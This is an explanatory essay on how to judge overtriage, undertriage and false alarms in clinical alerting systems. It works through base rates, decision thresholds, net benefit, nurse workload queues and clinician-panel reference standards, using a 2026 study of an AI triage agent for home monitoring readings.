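# Overtriage and Undertriage in Clinical Alerting: How to Judge Whether Extra Escalations Are Defensible

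## What overtriage, undertriage and a false alarm are

Clinical alerting systems sort patients by how soon they need attention. They include the triage scales nurses use in emergency departments, intensive care monitors, online symptom checkers, and programmes that collect blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. All of them escalate some patients who do not need it and miss some who do.

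Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, describe a reading from one such home programme. An 82-year-old woman's cuff recorded a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. She had heart failure, kidney disease and severe lung disease, and had been hospitalised with acute respiratory failure two months earlier. Sentinel, an AI agent that reviews a patient's records before rating a reading, rated this one an emergency, which calls for contact within 60 minutes. At least two of the three clinicians who rated the same reading chose "monitor", meaning a review within 14 days.

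The alert would be a mistake if the cuff was faulty. On some views, it would also be a mistake simply because most of the clinicians disagreed, or because a phone call found her well. These are different complaints, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

### Levels, errors and the reference standard

An urgency level specifies what response a reading needs and how soon. Sentinel and the clinicians used four levels: "emergency" (contact within the hour), "urgent" (contact within a day), "monitor" (review within two weeks) and "not an issue" (no response). Kim and colleagues call the top two actionable. An escalation is an alert, or a raised urgency level, that calls for a clinician to act sooner.

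The cut-offs are partly convention, and home programmes set them differently. The programme in *Digitally Based Blood Pressure Self-Monitoring Program That Promotes Hypertension Self-Management* would give a reading of 172/117 a yellow alert, after which staff watch the readings for another 7 to 10 days before writing to the patient's doctor. Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, analysed a Philadelphia trial in which a single diastolic reading (the lower number) of 110 was enough for study staff to message the clinician.

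Overtriage means assigning a patient a more urgent level than the reference standard does, and undertriage means assigning a less urgent one. The severity gap is the number of levels between the two ratings, with a sign for direction, so the woman's reading has a gap of +2. An undertriaged patient may get worse while waiting. Overtriage uses up scarce care, and *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* adds that it can hurt the patient directly through unnecessary tests and treatments.

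The reference standard is the judgement or outcome that a triage decision is compared with. It varies widely between studies and may itself be wrong. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four prospective studies of automated triage with real primary care patients. The four studies used different reference standards: a nurse's assessment, a physician's assessment, a telephone nurse's advice, and whether the patient went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Reported overtriage ran from 8% to 29% and undertriage from 2% to 17.2%, but these figures can't be used to rank the tools because the studies also defined the terms differently. The 2% figure includes only cases where the missed urgency could have caused harm. In a Finnish study, 97.6% of the tool's ratings counted as safe, although only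 53.7% matched the nurse's exactly.

### Reading the two-by-two table

If the levels are merged into two, alert and no alert, the results fit in a small table. In the invented example below, a programme receives 1,000 home readings, of which 10 need prompt contact. The system correctly classifies 90% of those 10 and 90% of the other 990.

| | Needs prompt contact | Does not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
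| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients needing contact who get an alert (9 of 10, or 90%). Specificity is the share of the other patients who get no alert (891 of 990, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for patients who need contact (9 of 108, or about 8%).

So eleven alerts in every twelve are false, from a system that is right nine times in ten. The cause is the base rate, the share of readings that truly need contact. True alerts can only come from the 10 patients who need a call, false ones come from the 990 who don't, and a tenth of the large group swamps nine tenths of the small one. As a formula:

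positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the base rate rises from 1% to 20%, the same system produces 180 true alerts and 80 false ones, a positive predictive value of 69%. At a base rate of 1%, the system would need a specificity of about 99% for even half of its alerts to be correct.

A published positive predictive value depends on how common actionable cases were in the study. Sentinel's actionable alerts had a positive predictive value of 63.9% against the clinicians' majority vote, with 88.5% sensitivity and 85.7% specificity. The clinicians had judged 22% of the readings actionable. If only 2% had been actionable, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 11%.

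For very high blood pressure, the base rate depends heavily on where the patient is seen. Patel, Young and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and outcomes of patients presenting with hypertensive urgency*, followed people who came to Cleveland Clinic offices with very high pressure but no acute organ damage. According to Shaughnessy's summary, 0.1% had a major cardiovascular event within seven days and 0.9% within six months. Paini, Tarozzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiovascular prognosis in patients admitted to an emergency department*, studied an Italian emergency department where 18% of patients at or above 180/120 had a hypertensive emergency, in which the pressure is already damaging organs. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the first figures count later events and the 18% counts damage on arrival. Liberman, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of MACE After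 Emergency Department Visits for Hypertensive Urgency*, found that short-term cardiovascular risk rose substantially after emergency visits for high pressure without organ damage. The absolute risk may still be small, but the relative rise is a reason not to apply the office figures to sicker patients.

A low base rate also makes undertriage look less serious than it is. The one missed patient in the table is 0.1% of the readings but 10% of the people who needed a call. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied a five-level triage scale across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. They estimated that nurses overtriaged 28.9% of visits and undertriaged only 3.3%, yet the scale's sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%.

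### Four things that people call a false alarm

The term "false alarm" is used for at least four different things, and some definitions are broader than others. AAMI, a US association for medical instrumentation, uses it in *improving clinical alarm management* (2017) only for an alarm with no valid triggering event in the patient or the equipment. OpenAnesthesia's *clinical alarms and alarm fatigue* also includes alarms caused by overly cautious thresholds, where the measurement may be accurate. Others count every alarm that led to no treatment.

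One kind of false alarm is the measurement artefact. If the cuff is too small or the arm hangs down during a blood pressure reading, the result will be wrong. Measuring again usually shows whether this happened. Clinicians running the app in *A Nudge Theory–Based Mobile Health Intervention for Self-Management* check alerts for measurement error, retrain the patient where they suspect it, ask for a new reading and regrade the risk. Most of the work on reducing alarms reviewed in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* targets technical errors of this kind rather than clinical relevance. This focus is understandable, because artefacts are the only kind of false alarm that nobody would defend.

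A correct reading may also need no action. In the Philadelphia trial, clinicians left the care plan unchanged after 209 of 552 alerts. They recorded a reason for 13 of these, such as a normal reading at a recent visit. For another 106, two physicians reviewed the records and inferred that the pressure was close to target or falling, or that a new drug had not yet had time to work. The other 90 had no visible reason, and some of those may have been good alerts that someone neglected, so inaction is weak evidence that an alert was useless.

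Intensive care researchers also use the word "actionable", but for a stricter test. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites an international standard under which an alarm is actionable if it calls for an intervention within a set time to prevent or counteract deterioration. Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms meet that definition. But Ruppel, who reviewed studies of alarm relevance, argues in AACN's *AJCC Article* that nurses use alarms to follow changes in a patient, so an alarm can be informative without requiring immediate action.

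When a reasonable suspicion proves wrong, the same triage decision can count as correct or as overtriage, depending on the study's definition. A nurse might place a man with crushing chest pain at level II, the second most urgent, and his blood tests and heart tracing might both come back normal. Sax and colleagues would count him as correctly triaged, because their rule calls a level II patient overtriaged only if he used fewer than two types of resource, and the blood tests and the tracing are two. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a Brazilian study, compares the nurse's level on arrival with the level a physician assigns at the end of the visit. By then the physician has the test results, which the nurse did not have, and may well assign a lower level, in which case the man counts as overtriaged.

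The remaining kind is disagreement about urgency. In *Detecting Patient Deterioration Early Using Continuous Heart rate and Respiratory rate Measurements*, two intensive care physicians looked at sensor data from hospital patients with COVID-19 and marked the points they thought deserved an alarm. They marked 62 between them and agreed on 6, so whether a given moment deserved an alarm depended mostly on which physician was looking. The study later scored 49 of the 62 as false because no event in the medical record matched them.

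### Four meanings of "clinically defensible"

To call an escalation clinically defensible is to say that someone could justify it on the information available at the time. That leaves the standard of justification open, and at least four are in use:

- Some competent clinician would have escalated. Ratings by individual clinicians, and expert re-review of disputed alerts, speak to this.
- Most competent clinicians would have escalated. The evidence here is a panel whose members rate the case independently, scored by majority vote.
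- The expected benefit of escalating exceeded the expected harm. This takes a decision analysis, fed with the probability that the patient is in danger and a judgement of how many false alarms one missed case is worth.
- The patient turned out to need it. Only following patients up, or going through their later records, can show this.

Requiring only that some competent clinician would agree with a decision is so lenient that an alert and a decision to ignore it can both pass. Lee and colleagues in effect applied this standard to inaction. When their two reviewers disagreed about whether there was a clinical rationale for leaving treatment unchanged, they sided with the reviewer who saw one.

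Moving from "most" to "some" changes a system's score considerably. Against the majority vote, 52 of Sentinel's 144 actionable alerts were false. Kim and colleagues also scored the same ratings against the highest level that any of the three clinicians had chosen, and their percentages imply about 26 false alerts out of 166. The totals differ because the majority vote drops the 33 readings on which all three clinicians disagreed. Sensitivity fell from 88.5% to 80.0% because more readings counted as needing prompt contact.

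Judging an alert by the patient's outcome is fundamentally different because it uses information that nobody had when the alert went off. Luck can therefore make a careless alert look justified or a careful one look mistaken.

The case of the woman with the reading of 172/117 shows how much the four can differ. Two physicians re-reviewed her case with access to Sentinel's reasoning, and both chose emergency. So some competent clinicians would have escalated, though most of the original panel would not have.

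It is harder to say whether the expected benefit exceeded the harm. AHA's *Top Things to Know*, the American Heart Association's summary of the 2025 US guideline, recommends timely outpatient treatment even above 180/120 when there is no evidence of acute organ damage, and her pressure was below both numbers. But a cuff cannot rule out organ damage, her pulse had dropped by 52 beats a minute since the previous reading, and she was frail enough that a real deterioration could have moved fast. The answer probably also depends on what the escalation leads to. A phone call within the hour takes little effort and seems worth making even if the chance of danger is a few per cent, but it is much less clear whether an ambulance would be justified.

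The study reports no patient outcomes, so we don't know what happened to her. Judged by outcome, the alert would be a false alarm if a nurse had phoned, found her comfortable and got a repeat reading of 150/85, but correct if she had had a stroke that evening. In both cases, Sentinel and the clinicians would have had the same information when they rated the reading.

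## Decision theory: how many false alarms one caught case is worth

One of the standards of defensibility above is that the expected benefit of escalating exceeds the expected harm. Decision theory can be used to calculate whether an escalation meets this standard from the probability that the patient needs prompt contact and the trade-off ratio, which is the number of false alarms judged as bad as one missed case.

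### The alert threshold

Call the probability p. If the patient does need contact, an alert brings a benefit B, the harm it prevents. If she doesn't, the alert does harm H: a nurse's time, a worried evening, perhaps a needless test. Escalating has the better expected result when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms in p to the left gives p × (B + H) > H, and so

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the alert threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, which is the trade-off ratio. If a miss is as bad as R false alarms, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + R). A ratio of 9 means alerting at a 10% chance of danger, and a ratio of 99 means alerting at 1%. A service that alerts only when danger is more likely than not is treating a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

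B is the harm that the alert prevents, not the harm of the disease, so it is easy to overstate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth giving only to people whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% equals the 1% risk of the side effect. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. Similarly, a phone call that rarely changes what happens to the patient is justified only when the probability of danger is high, however severe the danger is.

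The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the threshold rule in 1975 for the choice between treating and not treating. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

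Most alerts from a home monitoring programme belong in that middle band, because they trigger a phone call or a repeat reading. Suppose, for illustration, that missing an emergency is as bad as 50 needless phone calls, and that sending a needless ambulance is as bad as 20 needless calls. The threshold for phoning is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. The threshold for sending an ambulance, if phoning weren't possible, is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. If the 82-year-old woman with the reading of 172/117 had a 10% chance of being in danger, it was right to call her within the hour but wrong to send an ambulance she hadn't asked for.

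### Net benefit

The threshold settles a single decision. To score a whole system, Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP ÷ n − w × FP ÷ n

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and n the number of patients or readings assessed. The weight w is the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss, which equals 1 ÷ R. The formula omits misses because the number of patients who need contact is fixed, so every true alert means one fewer miss.

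Vickers and colleagues compare the weight given to false alarms to an exchange rate. Just as a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars must convert currencies to calculate her profit, false alarms must be converted into true alerts to calculate net benefit. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 true cases per 100 patients with no false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with two lines for comparison that show alerting on everyone and alerting on no one. A system is useful at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than both. The authors' invented example concerns which men with a raised blood marker should have a prostate biopsy. A prediction model has a higher net benefit than doing a biopsy on every man unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. The authors stop the plot at 20% because, in their view, no reasonable doctor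 or patient would demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. For skin cancer, where a biopsy is minor, they think a threshold of 2% or 3% might be plausible.

### Three alerting rules on the same readings

Kim and colleagues ran two simpler rules on the readings they gave to Sentinel. The fixed rule uses standard cut-offs, such as a systolic pressure above 140 or a weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day. The adaptive rule compares each reading with the patient's previous 30 days and alerts when it is far outside the usual range or has changed unusually fast. The clinicians judged 104 of 467 readings actionable by majority vote.

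| Rule | True alerts | False alerts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent (Sentinel) | 92 | 52 | 12 |
| Fixed rule | 102 | 148 | 2 |
| Adaptive rule | 19 | 22 | 85 |
| Alert on everything | 104 | 363 | 0 |
| Alert on nothing | 0 | 0 | 104 |

The fixed rule catches 10 more cases than the agent but raises 96 more false alarms, so it is better only if one miss is worse than 9.6 false alarms. This corresponds to a threshold probability of about 9.4%. Alerting on everything catches the remaining 2 cases but raises another 215 false alarms, so it is better than the fixed rule only if one miss is worse than about 107 false alarms.

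The agent is better than having no alerts only if a miss is more than 0.57 times as bad as a false alarm (52 ÷ 92). The adaptive rule is never the best choice. It beats the agent only when a miss is less than 0.41 times as bad as a false alarm, and in that range having no alerts is better still. The rule does poorly, Kim and colleagues explain, because it judges each patient against her own usual readings, so a patient whose readings are always bad looks normal.

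The next table gives the net benefit for six trade-off ratios, in true alerts per 100 readings. A perfect system would score 22.3.

| One miss is as bad as | Threshold | Agent | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule | Alert on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 8.6 | −9.9 | −0.6 | −55.5 |
| 4 false alarms | 20% | 16.9 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 9 false alarms | 10% | 18.5 | 18.3 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
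| 19 false alarms | 5% | 19.1 | 20.2 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| 49 false alarms | 2% | 19.5 | 21.2 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| 199 false alarms | 0.5% | 19.6 | 21.7 | 4.0 | 21.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent struck the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. On these numbers, that is true if a miss is as bad as between 0.57 and 9.6 false alarms, and false if it is worse than that. I suspect many clinicians would say that failing to call a patient who needs a call today is worse than making ten unnecessary calls, in which case the crude rule is better.

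### How far the comparison can be trusted

These calculations assume the panel's labels are correct. The break-even figure depends on a difference of ten cases, so a few wrong labels would change it a lot. Suppose five of the readings that only the fixed rule flagged, and that the panel judged not to need prompt contact, did need it. The rule would then catch 15 more cases with 91 more false alarms, and it would be the better choice if one caught case were worth more than about 6 false alarms. If instead three of its extra catches did not need prompt contact, it would catch 7 more cases with 99 more false alarms, and the break-even figure would be about 14.

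Ten cases is also a small sample. Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't decide the choice, just as a commuter with records for two bus routes should take the one that has been quicker on average, even if the difference could be chance. But they accept that confidence intervals help in deciding whether to collect more data, and here more data would clearly be worth collecting.

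The calculation also counts every actionable case equally, although some are more serious than others. According to figures derived from the published tables, the agent and the fixed rule both alerted on all 24 readings that the panel called emergencies. The fixed rule's ten extra catches were all "urgent", meaning contact within a day. Each is therefore worth less than the word "miss" suggests, particularly in a programme where the patient may well take another reading the next day. The false alarms differ too. The panel saw no issue in 52 of the fixed rule's 148 false alarms and 9 of the agent's 52, and rated the rest "monitor".

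Merging the levels also hides a weakness in the fixed rule, which has no emergency level. It mixed the 24 emergencies in with its 250 urgent alerts. The agent rated 56 readings as emergencies, including 23 of the 24. For deciding whom to phone within the hour, the fixed rule is no better than phoning no one. The agent is better than phoning no one or phoning everyone if one caught emergency is worth anywhere from about 1.4 to 410 false alarms. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure from yes-or-no choices to a continuum of decisions, which is closer to what triage with several levels requires.

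The base rate matters even more. If only 2% of readings were actionable, instead of 22%, and each rule's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the fixed rule would beat the agent only at a ratio above about 135, and the agent would beat having no alerts only at a ratio above about 8. A service therefore can't use the study's figure of 9.6 and has to recalculate it for its own mix of patients.

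### Who sets the ratio, and when

Part of the trade-off ratio is measurable, such as how long a needless call takes and how often a day's delay leads to a stroke. But no measurement shows how many anxious evenings and nurse-hours avoiding one stroke is worth. Vickers and colleagues treat this as a preference that varies between patients: a man with school-age children may want a biopsy at a risk that an older man, wary of invasive procedures, would rather live with.

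An alerting system has to act before anyone has spoken to the patient, so somebody must choose a ratio, or at least a range, for the whole service. The developer is badly placed to choose it alone, because a missed stroke can end in a lawsuit against the developer, while false alarms mostly burden other people's staff. The clinicians who answer the alerts deal with every false alarm but may never hear about the misses. It would be better for the service to decide together with patients and front-line staff, and to publish the figure. They often don't need to agree on a single number. If everyone's ratio is between 2 and 8, the agent is the better choice for all of them, but if the ratios range from 5 to 30, the data above don't show whether it is.

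Investigators also have to choose the ratio before they see the results. The agent is best at 5 to 1, the fixed rule at 20 to 1, and alerting on everything at 150 to 1, so anyone who sees the table first can pick a reasonable-sounding ratio that favours the product they prefer. Vickers and colleagues call it a fundamental misunderstanding to use a decision curve to choose the best threshold. Investigators should first work out which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms of missed cases and false alarms, and then compare the systems across that range.

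Some fields build the ratio into the scoring. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) uses a public set of intensive care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. The set's standard score counts a missed true alarm five times as heavily as a false one. Researchers may disagree with that weight, but they can't adjust it afterwards because it is set in advance.

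Syed and Yasaei also set a limit in advance on the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. Such a limit implies a trade-off ratio. When they loosened it from 5% to 10%, the system silenced roughly 5,400 more false alarms and 585 more genuine ones across all their test runs, or about nine false alarms for each genuine one. Although 10% may sound strict, a hospital that thinks a genuine alarm is worth 20 false ones should reject the looser limit.

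The trade-off ratio for an alerting system is the number of additional false alarms that would be accepted to catch one more case. Kim and colleagues report that the agent rated 105 readings too high and 38 too low, and they describe this ratio of 2.8 to one as a deliberate tilt towards safety. But the proportion of errors in each direction depends on how many patients were ill to begin with, so these counts do not give the trade-off ratio.

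### When false alarms compete for the same staff

The usual argument for accepting a high ratio of false alarms to caught cases is that a missed case is irreversible and a false alarm is manageable. Kim and colleagues make this argument for Sentinel, on the condition that alert volume stays within clinical capacity. They say Sentinel meets this condition, but the study ran on historical data and did not measure workload.

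The argument is also awkward for them, because if misses are that much worse than false alarms, the ratio is well above 9.6 and the fixed rule beats the agent. The agent could then be the better choice only if the proviso holds, so the proviso deserves a proper test.

Suppose the 467 readings were one day's work for two nurses, who phone patients in the order the alerts arrive. A call takes ten minutes on average, so together they can make 12 an hour. Alerts arrive at random around the clock. One patient an hour is a real emergency who needs contact within 60 minutes, which matches the 24 emergencies in the study. Standard queueing formulas give the waits below. The last column shows the number of extra false alarms per additional emergency patient who waits over an hour, compared with the row above.

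| Alerts per hour | Average wait | Patients waiting over an hour | Extra false alarms per late emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 minutes | 0.1% | – |
| 8 | 8 minutes | 1% | about 220 |
| 10 | 23 minutes | 10% | about 22 |
| 11 | 53 minutes | 32% | about 5 |

At 12 an hour the queue never stops growing. A false alarm in the last row, like one in the second, takes ten minutes of a nurse's time and does no harm to the patient it concerns. But when the nurses are nearly always busy, those ten minutes add to other patients' waits, and five false alarms make one emergency late. If a late emergency is as bad as a missed one, that service can't treat a miss as equal to 50 false alarms, because five already do as much harm as a miss.

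The agent's 144 alerts come to 6 an hour, the top row of the table. The fixed rule's 250 come to 10.4 an hour, with an average wait of 31 minutes, and about one patient in six waits more than an hour. Since the fixed rule doesn't mark emergencies, the nurses can't take them first, and about 4 of the 24 would get their call late. So the rule catches ten more patients who needed contact within a day but delays about four who needed it within the hour. I would not accept those delays to catch the extra ten, although the rule has the higher simple net benefit at any ratio between 9.6 and 107.

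Whether the false alarms are manageable depends as much on staffing as on the alert. A third nurse would bring the fixed rule's average wait back under three minutes, and most of the cost of its false alarms would then be that nurse's salary. Sorting the queue by urgency also helps, because lower-level false alarms no longer delay emergencies much, though false emergencies still do.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate a "realized net benefit", the net benefit a system can achieve with the resources available. They show how it shrinks for a hypothetical intensive care admission model when only three beds are free. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers some of the loss, but each false positive then carries a heavier penalty. The bed limit also changes which strategy is best, so a hospital should run this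 calculation before it switches a system on.

Researchers in disaster medicine have argued about the same point for years, because a bombing or a train crash can fill a hospital within the hour. According to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Triage Study Challenges Notions of Emergency Medical Response to Disaster*, people previously believed that deaths rise linearly with overtriage. In *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong tested this with a simulation that varied triage accuracy and the hospital's capacity to treat. They concluded that in most such incidents triage accuracy mattered less than the number of critical casualties relative to that capacity. Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues (2008) replied with an editorial subtitled "The evidence says 'yes'".

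The queue example suggests that both could be partly right, because overtriage does little harm when there is spare capacity and a great deal when there isn't. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty*, another computer model, suggests a partial remedy. In that model, sorting casualties in successive steps at 80% accuracy let trauma teams hold out about as long as perfect sorting in a single step, though they spent less time on each urgent casualty.

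### A modelled exchange in emergency departments

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies published in October, is the most recent attempt to quantify the trade-off between false alarms and caught cases in hospital triage. In the four studies of adult emergency patients that could be pooled, the AI models had an average area under the curve of 0.874. This is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill above one who didn't. It measures only ranking and doesn't show how many alerts a department would get at a given threshold.

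The reviewers took the studies that reported sensitivity and specificity at a set threshold and applied those figures to 10,000 hypothetical visits. Where a study gave no rate of critical illness, they typically assumed 5% to 10%. Across those visits, the AI models would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses than standard triage and produce 45 to 120 more false escalations. The reviewers present these projections from past data as illustrations.

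The published ranges don't show which increase in critical illnesses caught goes with which increase in false escalations. Pairing the extremes gives between 1.2 and 10 extra false escalations for each additional critical illness caught. Anyone who thinks that missing a critical illness is worse than ten needless escalations should therefore accept the exchange even in the least favourable pairing. The reviewers' cost scenarios also favour the exchange when they assign a high enough cost to a missed case, as the formula implies.

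Their model assumes that workload rises in a straight line with the number of errors. That assumption failed in the queue example, but it probably matters less here because the extra load is small. A department with 200 visits a day takes 50 days to see 10,000 patients, so it would have 1 to 2.5 extra false escalations a day. The fixed rule for home readings, scaled up in the same way, would add more than 2,000 per 10,000. A department already treating patients in the corridor may still struggle with two more a day, since each one can occupy a bed and a doctor for far longer than a ten-minute call.

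## Clinician panels: disagreement and severity gaps

The comparison of alerting rules above treated the panel's labels as correct. But the labels are opinions, because no blood test or scan shows how soon a patient needs a phone call. Combining the same opinions differently would have given different labels. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) includes expert panels among the methods for evaluating a test that has no error-free reference.

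### From three ratings to one label

Kim and colleagues took 500 readings from 340 patients over 24 hours on a weekday in 2026: 228 blood pressures, 195 oxygen levels and 77 weights. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated them on the four levels described earlier, with three clinicians rating each reading. They saw the reading, a 30-day chart, the patient's diagnoses and hospital stays, a year of clinical notes and summaries of recent calls. All six clinicians co-wrote the paper, but they couldn't see each other's ratings or the agent's.

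*Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found that most panels had two or three members. Only 29 of the papers explained what happened when the experts disagreed.

Kim and colleagues used the level that at least two of the three clinicians chose, which left out 33 of the 500 readings because all three chose different levels. Two of the four levels call for contacting the patient within a day, so on each of these 33 readings at least one clinician wanted prompt contact and at least one didn't. The agent had alerted on 22 of the 33 (67%), compared with 144 of the other 467 (31%).

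*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of written cases for testing language models, used the median of five emergency physicians' ratings for each case. The physicians could choose a label between two neighbouring levels if both seemed defensible. When their ratings remained far apart, the investigators moved the case to a separate set of ambiguous cases instead of forcing a single answer.

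Another option is to use the highest rating any clinician gave, which, as noted earlier, roughly halves the number of the agent's alerts that count as false. This rule is attractive for safety, and AnsibleHealth, the company behind Sentinel, sent a reading to the clinical team at once if any reviewer rated it urgent or emergency. When the rule is used for scoring, however, the result depends on how many clinicians rate each reading. If each clinician independently has a 10% chance of calling a harmless reading urgent, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three clinicians and 65% with ten, and with a large enough panel almost any alert would count as justified.

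Clinicians can also discuss cases until they agree. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, and discussion raised their agreement from 52% to 94% without raising their average confidence. Latent class analysis, a statistical alternative, treats the truth as unknown and estimates all the raters' accuracies together from the pattern of agreement. Its weakness, according to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, is that models with different assumptions about why raters agree can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates.

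### How much the clinicians disagreed

Two clinicians rating the same reading chose the same level 59.7% of the time on average, with individual pairs ranging from 46.2% to 69.1%. All three agreed on 214 of the 500 readings (42.8%). When each clinician re-rated 20 readings, the new ratings matched their original ones 75.8% of the time on average, but only 55% for one physician. One clinician rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, and another rated 16% as emergencies.

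Some of this may reflect haste. The clinicians had no time limit, but the physicians' median times per reading ranged from 7 to 12 seconds and the nurse practitioners' from 24 to 28 seconds.

Clinicians don't always disagree this much. In *Comparison of three emergency department triage systems among Thai medical students*, panels of three emergency physicians, one panel for each triage scale, rated 150 written patient cards. At least two of the three agreed on every card, and the third was never more than one level away. But each panel came from the group responsible for its scale and was applying written criteria to standardised cards, which is easier than fitting a rule to a home reading from a 70-year-old with many chronic conditions.

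The agent matched individual clinicians 62.1% of the time, slightly more often than they matched each other. A competent human rater would therefore not have scored much higher against the majority labels, which makes the agent's 69.4% exact agreement with them better than it sounds.

### Leave-one-out comparison

A clinician's own vote helps set the majority label, so scoring clinicians against that label inflates their scores. A leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage. Kim and colleagues scored each clinician against the level the other two had agreed on, then scored the agent against the same labels. The table pools the results for the six clinicians, and some counts are calculated from the published percentages.

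| | Same level | Too high | Too low | Emergencies caught | Actionable readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 642 of 895 (71.7%) | 146 (16.3%) | 107 (12.0%) | 24 of 40 | 107 of 154 |
| Agent | 676 of 895 (75.5%) | 169 (18.9%) | 50 (5.6%) | 39 of 40 | 140 of 154 |

The agent was better than every individual clinician at catching emergencies, but one nurse practitioner caught 20 of 21 actionable readings, while the agent caught 19 of the same 21. Kim and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the agent beat every clinician at both. But the same nurse practitioner caught only one of eight emergencies and rated a third of readings too high.

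The method can score a clinician only on readings where the other two agreed. This requirement excluded between 35.6% and 46.0% of each clinician's 250 readings, mostly the hard ones. If two clinicians call a reading an emergency and the third calls it urgent, the method scores only the third clinician's rating, as an error. It excludes the other two ratings because, for each of them, the remaining pair disagrees. A unanimous reading counts three times, as a success for each clinician.

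The panel's labels are weakest for urgent readings, where a mistake matters most. Its 24 emergencies produced 40 scored ratings, so 8 were unanimous (24 successes) and 16 were split two to one (16 errors). A single vote therefore decided two thirds of the emergencies in the reference standard. By the same arithmetic, all three clinicians chose the same level for only 25 of the 104 actionable readings, compared with 189 of the other 363. For 47 of the 104, the third clinician saw no need to contact the patient within a day.

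The agent rated all 8 unanimous emergencies as emergencies, and 15 of the 16 split ones. But the majority agreed with only 23 of its 56 emergency ratings, a precision of 41%. A system that called everything an emergency would have caught 40 out of 40. The leave-one-out results don't include precision for emergencies, so they don't show whether a clinician who gave emergency ratings as often would have caught as many.

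Leaving one clinician out also doesn't correct for the fact that all of them worked from a prepared summary. If two clinicians overlook the same detail, their shared mistake counts as the correct answer, and anyone who notices the detail is marked wrong. The agent searched the patient's records instead, making about ten queries per reading, and Kim and colleagues accept that this difference may explain part of its lead. The comparison supports the claim that the agent catches more than a clinician who glances at a summary, but it doesn't show how the agent would compare with a clinician who had time to go through the full record.

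### Severity gaps

Exact agreement counts every error equally, whether the system rates a harmless reading "monitor" or "emergency", while the severity gap distinguishes errors by size. The next table breaks down the agent's 105 overtriaged readings (22.5%) and 38 undertriaged readings (8.1%) by severity gap, alongside the two simpler rules. The counts are taken or rebuilt from the published tables.

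| Compared with the majority | Agent | Fixed rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more levels too high | 17 | 52 | 12 |
| One level too high | 88 | 131 | 41 |
| Same level | 324 | 250 | 234 |
| One level too low | 36 | 34 | 105 |
| Two or more levels too low | 2 | 0 | 75 |
| Average signed gap | +0.18 | +0.43 | −0.43 |

The signs matter. Without them, the fixed and adaptive rules look similar, although one exaggerates urgency about as much as the other understates it.

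The fixed rule undertriaged 34 cases, none by more than one level, and the agent undertriaged 38. But the rule's 34 include all 24 emergencies, which it rated urgent because it has no higher level. Only one of the agent's 38 was an emergency, and 25 were "monitor" readings that it called "not an issue". A note under the fixed rule's table in the paper's appendix wrongly includes the 24 emergencies in its count of overtriage. It gives 172 of the rule's 250 urgent ratings as overtriage, but the table shows 148.

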